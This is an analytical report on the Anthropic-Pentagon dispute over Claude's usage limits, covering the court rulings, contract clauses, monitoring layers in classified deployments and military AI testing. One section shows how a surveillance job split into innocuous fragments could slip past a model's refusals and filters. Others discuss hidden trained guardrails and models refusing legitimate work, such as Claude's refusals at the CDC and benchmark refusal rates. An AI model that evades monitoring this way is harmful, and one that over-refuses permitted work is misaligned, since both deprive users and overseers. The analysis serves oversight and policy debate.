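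The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

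Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged polite emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei wrote on 15 January that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and did not mean to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, under which he could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem to contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that the government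 needs it. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

President Trump responded in a post the next day, ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have applied even to a military caterer that used Claude for routine office work.

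OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. The contract language it published permits use for all lawful purposes, then adds limits. The weapons clause depends on what the law or "Department policy" requires and gives no date for either. A separate sentence on testing autonomous systems cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023.

OpenAI maintains that the agreement holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, even if they later change. That seems right for the testing sentence. But a Pentagon lawyer could argue that "Department policy" in the weapons clause means the policy on the day of the strike, and a few more words would have prevented this. The limit on tracking Americans that the two sides added on 2 March is closer to a named prohibition and depends less on later changes to the rules. OpenAI has also pointed out that it could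 end the contract if the Pentagon breached it, but a change of policy is not a breach.

In a memo to his staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to "safety theater". His verdict warrants some caution because OpenAI was a rival that had just taken his customer, but the weapons clause does give the Pentagon considerable discretion.

On 4 March Anthropic received two formal notices. One cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The next day the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and told them to write the ban into current and future contracts.

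Negotiations continued even after Michael signed a memo on 2 March that called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two places because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her order covers the § 3252 designation, Trump's instruction to the agencies and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with the company.

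Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 for fear of attacks through a globalised technology industry. Lin held that it covers covert acts and hacks. A company does neither when it openly insists on a contract term and explains why.

The government's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced sworn statements that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government did not rebut these statements, but argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Many suppliers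 of defence software could do the same to their own products, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The remaining issue was trust, and Michael's memo ranks four reasons for losing it: Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms, had asked for an "approval role" in operations, had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. Lin found little support for the claims about the approval role and the questioning. The "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the Pentagon could call in real time to seek an exception to a red line. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

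The court concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The government argued that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and raised no supply-chain concerns until the dispute became public. She also cited Hegseth's talk of “arrogance” and an email indicating that Michael thought a deal was close. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether it could lawfully end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

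The procedure was poor as well. Department rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The department was also supposed to tell Congress which milder measures it had considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to the committees didn't include this information.

On Lin's reading, the government may not brand a supplier an enemy for arguing in public about a contract term. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means, so other suppliers that refuse a term can still lose the contract.

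### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

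On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. Section 4713 is broader than § 3252 because it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, close to running or controlling something. The test was the company's conduct, so the government did not have to show hostile intent.

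On this reading, an ordinary design decision can count as manipulation. If a company trains its model to decline tasks the military wants done, the training may put an operation at risk, whatever the company's motives. A legal analysis on Mondaq concludes that model training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can all qualify as manipulation if they risk denying or disrupting something the government needs.

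Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority relied on two points. Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, and Claude had supposedly refused government requests on some occasions. The majority did not rely on a remote off-switch because the government had abandoned that claim. Anthropic had since resolved the problems with refusals. The California record describes one such problem, when the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That record contains no indication that anyone at the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

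At the hearing in May, Katsas said that, leaving aside the rhetoric and the alleged kill switch, the Pentagon was still worried that the model is unpredictable. Rao called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry is reasonable, because a supplier that believes a use is wrong has a motive to train its model to resist that use, and a customer may not find the resistance in testing.

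But this argument applies to every large model, since all of them are opaque, including those of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms. If hidden training was the real danger, a deal with Anthropic on 27 February would not have reduced it, because the Pentagon would have had the same model and no easier way to inspect it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, better explained what set Anthropic apart when she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. That is a worry about the supplier's future demands, which a buyer would normally address by choosing another supplier.

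The majority also found no retaliation, because in its view the designation responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not to its public advocacy on AI safety. The two courts disagree most directly on this point. They applied different statutes on supply-chain risk, so they could define the term differently without contradicting each other, but they drew opposite conclusions about why the same officials acted as they did in the same week. Michael's memo gives some support to both conclusions, since it lists both the contract terms and the press statements.

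The department had also skipped the advance notice and chance to respond that § 4713 normally requires. The majority called this harmless because the process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Lin had rejected a similar argument about § 3252 a month earlier, reasoning that an official committed to a decision might still have changed his mind if he had better information. Her view seems sounder, because the majority's view makes the protection weakest against an official who has already made up his mind.

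Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the definition of a supply-chain risk. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but this is almost certainly an error for "did not", since she would otherwise have had little reason to dissent on that ground. She had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

### The further challenge

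On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over all contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. It also argues that the department bypassed the required notice, that the ruling conflicts with earlier due process decisions, and that the panel ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

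Supporters of the petition include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The government filed its opposition on 18 November. It told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with other contractors' interest in the case.

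By 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

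For now, the § 4713 order is in effect but the § 3252 designation is not. Under the procurement rules, a contracting officer can apply the order to a particular contract, which bars the contractor and its subcontractors from supplying Claude to the Pentagon under that contract, building it into a product or using it to do the work. An arms maker could still use Claude in an unrelated commercial business, but Mondaq advises such companies to be ready to document the separation. In effect, the order gives the government a flow-down clause that can keep a supplier out of contracts the supplier never signed.

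### What a supplier can still negotiate

A supplier's refusal to accept a contract term can count as a security risk under § 4713, as the D.C. panel reads it, if the restriction could deny the military something it needs and the defense secretary makes the required findings. The National Law Review notes that the government could use the same power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. Under the California court's reading of § 3252, such a refusal does not count as a security risk.

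This doesn't mean every refusal will lead to a designation. The Pentagon accepted contract limits from OpenAI, and Google's agreement also contains some, although by the panel's reasoning a filter that blocks a military request might also "manipulate" the product. The Pentagon can therefore accept one company's limits and treat another's as a threat, and suppliers can't reliably predict which it will do. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that it creates uncertainty for contractors.

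The best defence of the government's position is that nobody has a right to sell to the Pentagon. An army that cannot rely on a supplier should be able to keep that supplier's product out of its weapons, even when it is part of another company's product. This is a fair reason to want a power that reaches subcontractors, but Michael's memo did not include it among the reasons for the § 3252 designation. Lin also noted that ordinary procurement rules already offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

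Companies can still bargain over limits. The best evidence is that the Pentagon agreed on 2 March to amend OpenAI's contract with a clearer ban on tracking Americans, three days after blacklisting Anthropic over a similar limit. Officials seem more willing to accept a restriction when they can say they never intended to do what it forbids, and when the supplier is not fighting them in public. Avoiding a public fight may help a company get its clause, but the pressure to do so also discourages the people who know a model's faults from talking about them. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology.

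A supplier negotiating today should ask for the contract to cite dated versions of the rules it cares about, since agreeing would not require the Pentagon to give up anything it currently does. The supplier should also ask for notice when the Pentagon changes those rules. Otherwise, it may keep believing in a limit that the Pentagon no longer follows.

Audit rights are harder to get. The Pentagon has good reasons not to let company staff read classified prompts, and Anthropic could not see them even when relations were good. A supplier could more realistically ask that the department's inspector general, or another cleared reviewer, check a sample of uses and report whether they complied with the contract's limits, without revealing what the operations were. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have secured such a term.

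Exit terms need the most care, because the Pentagon's greatest fear was losing a model during combat. A supplier could give up any power to interrupt a system already in use and keep only the right to stop delivering new versions after a fixed transition period. Amodei's offer to help with a handover was a move toward such terms. But the D.C. panel counted possible future updates among its reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk, so a right to withhold updates might also alarm the Pentagon. A company that wants this right should probably negotiate it before the military depends on the model, while either side can still leave easily.

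## Enforcing limits inside classified systems

On a classified network, a supplier may never learn that a customer has broken a contract's limits, because armed forces keep these networks off the internet and admit only people with security clearance. Biddle reports that Dario Amodei, when asked by Bloomberg News, did not know whether the US had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war.

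Suppliers try to enforce their limits with a safety stack of trained refusals, filters, monitoring and staff. How well the stack works also depends on who hosts the model and who controls its updates, so the table includes both.

| Layer | What it can detect | Who can switch it off | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | A request that looks wrong by itself | Mainly the supplier, by training a different version | Refusals of legitimate work |
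| Input and output filters | Topics and patterns that someone has set them to find | Whoever runs the servers | Blocked or blank answers, some delay |
| Hosting | Nothing directly, but the host can run filters and keep logs | The customer, by moving to another host | A cloud model needs a connection |
| Usage logs | Patterns across many requests, usually afterwards | Whoever runs the system or controls access to the logs | A store of secrets that an enemy would like to steal |
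| Cleared supplier staff | What a project is for, if they work close to it | The government, which grants clearance and access | Outsiders in sensitive work |
| Control of updates | Nothing directly, but updates can improve the other layers | The customer, if it can decline a new version | Retesting, and possible changes in behaviour |

### Refusals and filters

A trained refusal is part of the model. The supplier trains the model to decline certain requests, and it will tend to decline them wherever it runs. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model called a classifier, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before they reach the user. The operator can change a filter without retraining the main model.

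Both layers work mostly from text. If an officer pastes in a list of coordinates, neither layer can detect where the list came from or how the officer will use the answer unless the request includes that information.

The commercial version of Claude has filters that can sometimes intervene during use. Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard. It gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The customer's side may therefore hold a list of the most worrying prompts that Anthropic, which set the red lines, cannot see.

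### Cloud, edge and the company in between

A cloud model runs in a data centre and users reach it over a network, while an edge model runs on the device that uses it, such as a drone or a soldier's laptop. Armed forces want edge models because they keep working when an enemy jams the connection, but jamming also cuts off any live monitoring by the supplier.

A supplier doesn't necessarily control an AI model that runs in the cloud. Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or a contractor, and a cloud company hosts it. According to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), which identifies the cloud company as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic can provide an update only if both that company and the government approve.

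An intermediary can also change which rules apply. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon had access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service while OpenAI banned military use. Microsoft had its own licence to the technology, and its service was not subject to the same policies.

### Logs, staff and updates

Logs are the only layer of enforcement that records what a customer does over weeks or months. They are useful to a supplier only if someone with clearance reads them and is allowed to tell the company about a problem without revealing the operation.

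Supplier staff can learn things that no log contains. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region (Biddle). Under the contract, they help government employees install and use the system. An engineer there may be the first to notice misuse, but will depend on the people misusing the system for access and may have come to like them.

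Updates are slow because a deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic has to train and test a new model to replace it. This protects the user from sudden changes, but it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault cannot fix it quickly.

### OpenAI's claim of independent verification

OpenAI claims to have a stronger arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* reports that OpenAI negotiated the right to build its own technical safeguards. OpenAI says the design limits deployment to the cloud, with no models on edge devices, gives the company "full discretion" over the safety stack, and keeps cleared engineers and researchers involved. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers.

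If OpenAI's classifiers run on the classified system and its cleared staff can read the results, OpenAI can learn much more than Anthropic could. A direct request to compile files on American protesters would probably trigger a classifier, and somebody at OpenAI could then ask the Pentagon about it.

But catching some violations is much easier than verifying that there are none. To verify that, OpenAI would need to know what each project was for, and its staff would need permission to report what they found. The amended contract has a section on "System Oversight", but the government redacted its entire text, so it might grant all of this or very little. The papers released so far on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no oversight section, according to Biddle.

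The word "independently" is also too strong. The government decides which OpenAI employees get clearance, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in not finding violations by a large customer. Outsiders can't check either party's account, since OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract.

OpenAI says publicly that it runs and updates the classifiers around its own models, but not whether it needs the Pentagon's approval for each change. The Pentagon justified blacklisting Anthropic partly by the fear that it could change Claude during an operation, which Anthropic had no means of doing. The Pentagon has since worked with cloud companies to make sure that Anthropic's leaders cannot make unilateral changes. If OpenAI can update its classifiers without approval, it has a power that the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic having. If it needs approval for each change, it does not have full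 discretion over its safety stack. Either arrangement could be sensible, but OpenAI should say which one it has.

### Strikes informed from the cloud

OpenAI argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model running on the device itself. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its connection, but it applies much less to the use of force in general. A model in a Virginia data centre could rank 80 targets in the morning, and aircraft with no AI on board could bomb them that afternoon. The model could also help engineers write the much smaller program that runs on a drone.

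Claude is a cloud model too, and the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification" (Biddle). This use didn't necessarily cross Anthropic's red lines, but it shows that a model running far from any weapon can still be closely involved in the decision to fire one.

A supplier that wants to limit its part in strikes therefore needs to know where the model's answers go. If they pass straight into a weapon's control software, the cloud connection is part of the weapon. If they go to an officer, the risk depends on how carefully the officer checks them.

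### One request, layer by layer

In the earlier example, a Pentagon office wants to search a year of purchased phone location data for people who regularly attend anti-war meetings. OpenAI's amended contract forbids this kind of deliberate tracking of Americans.

If an analyst typed the whole question into a chat window, the model might well refuse or a filter might block it, but large data jobs rarely work that way. Engineers usually divide them into small steps to save money and reduce errors, and many steps don't need a language model. An ordinary database could pick out the phones that were near the meeting hall on the right evenings. The model might receive only a list of times and coordinates for one numbered device, with an instruction to label the likely home and workplace. A delivery company studying its own drivers could send an identical request, so the step can look harmless even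 when nobody is trying to hide its purpose.

Almost nothing here would trigger the model's trained refusals. A filter could flag every set of coordinates inside the United States, but most of the flags would be false alarms, because the Pentagon also guards bases, moves supplies and responds to hurricanes there. Hosting the model gives OpenAI access to the fragments, but not to the database that connects each device to the meetings, which stays on the office's own machines.

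This would be easier to spot in the logs, where half a million nearly identical requests about phones in one city over a single weekend would look odd. Whoever reviewed them would still have to find out whether the phones belonged to troops on an exercise or to the public. An OpenAI engineer working with that office might know, but one at another command would probably never hear of the project. OpenAI could tighten its filters once it learned what had happened, but the office would already have its list of names.

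The customer holds the documents that would settle the matter: the record of the data purchase, the order that set the task and the legal advice. These documents matter even more because OpenAI's clause bans only *intentional* surveillance, and an order is much more likely than a list of coordinates to show a project's purpose.

A supplier could partly solve this by requiring each office to register an application's purpose, data source and legal basis before connecting it to the model. An official could lie on the form, but the false statement would then be on record under their name.

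### The fight over refusals

Refusals are the layer of enforcement that users notice most, and the Pentagon appears to have wanted fewer of them. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a clause from a contract amendment that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the amendment that day.

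OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that OpenAI accepted this clause. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the signed contract doesn't include it. That may well be true, but the official record is unclear. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon asked for the clause and that OpenAI's agreement to it is unproven.

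The Pentagon has good reasons to worry about refusals. A medic treating soldiers after a gas attack might ask how much nerve agent they had probably absorbed, and a model trained to avoid chemical weapons might refuse to answer. At a court hearing in July, a government lawyer contrasted AI with a rifle, which a buyer can take apart to check. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) records his argument that every new version of a model could contain a new guardrail that the supplier hadn't disclosed. The lawyer cited commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and said a similar failure in war could endanger troops and civilians.

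Models vary widely in how often they refuse military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused the most, at 98%, while GPT-5.2 refused 95% and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45%. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at two-thirds.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026), another test of models on military questions, found that outright refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, declining nine questions, or 1.7%.

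The choice of questions probably explains most of this gap. The veterans looked for realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe, so their results don't show how often a model would refuse a typical soldier. FitzGerald and his colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and benefits if general ones look unsuitable. We can't infer much from either result about Claude Gov or the version of OpenAI's model on classified networks, which suppliers can train differently. A contract requirement for "minimal refusal rates" means little unless the contract also specifies the questions.

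A low average refusal rate can also hide refusals on important questions. In *ARMOR 2025*, the few refusals tended to be on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees, where a soldier may badly need a correct answer about the law.

Vague answers may be worse than refusals, because an officer who gets a bland paragraph might think there is nothing more to know, when a refusal would have prompted them to look elsewhere. FitzGerald and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 deflected 13% of the veterans' questions, meaning that it avoided the question with generalities or changed the subject. Some models also returned blank answers, probably because of filters, and a user who gets one can't tell whether the system is broken.

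Suppliers still have a case for keeping some refusals. A refusal works before any harm occurs, and it doesn't require anyone at the company to read secret prompts. It might also preserve a little of the restraint that human soldiers show when they refuse an illegal order. A model that almost never refused would help carry out such an order as readily as it would answer the medic's question.

However, most of the refusals in the veterans' test probably don't enforce anyone's red lines. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists explaining terrorist tactics to a soldier among its red lines for the Pentagon. A supplier could train a military version to answer such questions while still refusing the few uses it has ruled out. OpenAI says it won't provide a model with its "guardrails off", but the model it provides could still have far fewer guardrails than ChatGPT.

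### Agreed limits, a duty officer and an outside inspector

The easiest remedy is for the two sides to agree beforehand what the model will refuse. They could write a list of test requests, some that it must answer and some that it must decline, and run the list on every new version before deployment. The Pentagon already tests new versions of Claude, so this would add little work. It would also ease fears of hidden guardrails, though no test can rule them out. OpenAI said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials, which would be a natural place to write a common list.

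No list will cover everything, so users also need someone to turn to when the model refuses. Emil Michael objected to calling the company, so the user could instead send the request to a named military officer on duty. The officer could approve it, find another way to do the work or uphold the refusal, and would have to record a reason. This would keep companies out of the chain of command. Anthropic seems to have been open to that principle, since on 4 March it offered a clause stating that its licence gave it no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

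A duty officer is useful when a decision can wait ten minutes, but a crew may have only 90 seconds to stop a missile. Before anyone installs the model, the company and the military should agree on what it will do in that situation, and the crew should have a way to work without it. The officer may also want the forbidden result as much as the person asking for it. If no one outside the command sees the approvals, the officer could start approving requests without scrutiny.

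Inspection by a cleared third party would address that weakness. Inspectors could come from the Pentagon inspector general's office, Congress's audit office or a research laboratory that neither side controls. They would compare a sample of requests, including all those where an officer had overruled a refusal, with the orders and data purchases behind them. This remedy is the most likely to work for the city search, because inspectors could put the harmless-looking fragments back together.

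Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that independent assessment would serve the public better than companies' reports on their own products. She was talking about forecasts of risk, but her objection about conflicts of interest applies at least as well to a company that checks its own customer.

The Pentagon could reasonably reply that each additional person with access to its secrets increases the risk of a leak. A small permanent team would limit that risk better than inspectors from every supplier. Inspection also comes too late for people already harmed by misuse, and it depends on the Pentagon handing over complete records. An inspector who could only read the logs would be in much the same position as OpenAI.

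The Pentagon and OpenAI could publish the parts of the "System Oversight" section that cover who reads the logs, who can change the filters and whether OpenAI's staff may report a breach to someone outside the command they work for. This would make the present arrangement easier to judge without revealing any operation.

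## Testing whether a system is reliable enough

An inspector can find out whether an armed force kept to the agreed uses of a model, but finding out whether the model performs well in those uses takes test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testers run the system and record what it does, then evaluate what the results mean for the mission. Verification checks that the engineers built what the specification described, and validation checks that the specification described what the users need. A program that reliably finds warehouses with lorries outside, as specified, could pass verification but fail validation if its users need to find rockets.

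### The steps of a test

Testers begin by defining the task and the conditions. "Find rocket depots" is too vague to test. A much better definition is "flag buildings that hold rockets, in drone video taken from 3,000 metres, by day or night, in towns and open country". A commander can also see from it which uses nobody has tested, such as finding depots in snow.

Next they choose how to count errors, ideally before anyone has results to defend. Missing a depot is a different error from mistaking a flour store for one, and engineers can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advises Pentagon program offices to choose these measures early with testers and operators, because a system with a good technical score may not perform well in the field.

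The test data should be new to the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires a set of test data that the developers never receive and that shares no examples with their training data. Otherwise, a detector could score well by memorising the buildings it trained on. The set also has to include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. Testers also have to attack the system, for instance by feeding it deceptive inputs or tampering with its training data.

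Then the people who will use the system try it out. Under the manual, testers check whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it leaves the conditions it can handle. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, calls for work on "calibrated trust", meaning that operators rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that remove most or all of the operator's role, so there may be nobody present to catch a mistake.

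A system needs retesting after any significant change, such as a new camera, a new version of the model or a new kind of enemy vehicle. The manual requires programs to decide in advance what will trigger a retest after fielding. It also requires testers to help detect data drift, which happens when data from the field stop resembling the test data.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

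| | Valid targets | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. The detector mistakes a small share of non-targets for targets, but non-targets outnumber targets 99 to 1.

Recall and precision are more useful measures than accuracy. This detector is 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds (95% here), and precision is the share of alarms that are right (16%). *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), a study of software that spots drones by their heat, reports the opposite of each, the share of drones missed and the share of alarms that are false.

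Precision also depends on where the army uses the detector. If half of the 10,000 objects were valid targets, as might happen over a tank column in open desert, the same detector would give 4,750 true alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. An army that tested it there and then used it over a city would greatly overestimate how often its alarms were right. To make even half of the alarms right in the original example, engineers would have to cut the share of non-targets it flags from 5% to just under 1%.

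A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If another such sensor with the same error rates examined the 590 flagged objects, about 90 targets and 25 other objects would remain, and 78% of the alarms would be right. In practice, the mistakes often have the same cause. A water tanker that looks like a missile launcher in one camera's image will probably look like one in another's, and the officer reviewing the alarm may also mistake it for one.

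### How many clean trials are enough

A manufacturer's demonstration of a gun turret shooting down 30 drones in a row would be weaker evidence of reliability than it might seem.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers conventionally set the 95% upper bound on *p* at the value that would give a clean run a 5% chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the turret would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If it failed once, it would need about 4,700 in total.

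Reliable systems can fail this test too. A turret that fails on average once in 10,000 shots has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000. To avoid rejecting such a turret, testers need to plan more trials and allow some failures.

Running 3,000 stored images through a detector takes minutes, but firing at 3,000 drones could take a year and a lot of money. Simulation can replace some of those firings, as the Pentagon's manual allows, but testers have to check against live trials that the simulated drones behave like real ones.

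The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble future use. Three thousand images from one flight over the same ten warehouses are closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000.

Neither assumption holds when an enemy adapts to a detector's weaknesses, which the weather can't do. If enemy soldiers learn that a net over the engine hides a truck from the detector, they will put nets on every truck. A failure that occurred once in 1,000 trials could become the normal result within a week, and it would affect every unit that used the same software.

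Since more trials of the same kind won't solve this, testers could have a team play the enemy and try to beat the system over several rounds, learning from each one. They could then report how long the team took and what it needed. That would give a commander some idea of how long the original failure rate will last, but no guarantee, since the real enemy may be cleverer than the team or have more time.

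### Recognising vehicles when conditions change

Recent experiments show how far performance can fall even when no enemy is trying to fool the system. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology collected more than 190,000 airborne radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. They trained recognition models on images taken under some conditions and tested them on images taken under others. The table gives the results for SARATR-X, the model that did best when training and test conditions matched.

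| What differed between training and test | Vehicles named correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing important | 96.4% |
| The radar's frequency band | 89.2% |
| How steeply the radar looked down | 39.9% |
| Which way the vehicle faced | 26.4% |
| The surroundings: bare ground in training, then city, factory or woodland | 19.5% |

In woodland, SARATR-X got 2.7% right, about the same as guessing at random among 40 types. No method scored above 33.6% across the cluttered scenes. The models had fewer training images in that experiment, but this explains only a little of the drop, because SARATR-X scored 85.2% in another matched test with a similar number.

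An army would use better data than this, and probably video or a second sensor as well. It could also train on woodland images if it had them, but it is least likely to have labelled pictures from an enemy's forests, where it is most likely to look for hidden vehicles. The frequency result also shows that some changes matter very little, though testers can't tell which ones without trying them.

An enemy can use camouflage to make its vehicles look different from those a detector was trained on. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its combined score for finding and naming vehicles, out of 100, was 86.6 for plain vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. The researchers, mostly from the Dutch defence laboratory TNO, then used an image generator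 to add branches and nets to the training photographs. This raised the score for camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering a bit less than half of the loss. A simpler method, pasting black bars over the photographs, raised it to 62.6.

The improvement did not extend to multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several sensors at once, until the team adjusted the generator using 14 real examples. An army would therefore need pictures of an enemy's new camouflage before it could train a system to detect it. The test used only 303 images of camouflage, mostly taken close up from the ground, so a drone looking for a small shape far below may well do worse.

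Systems that detect targets in images from heat-sensing cameras have the same problem. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports how closely one detector's results overlapped with the true targets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.608 on one collection of images to 0.001 on another, so a score from a single collection is very weak evidence of how such a system will perform elsewhere.

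### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

Every step of a test is harder for a frontier model than for these detectors, which have one job, because users can give the model any task they think of. The Pentagon's operational testing manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI. The Pentagon has promised to update it when methods for testing such systems mature.

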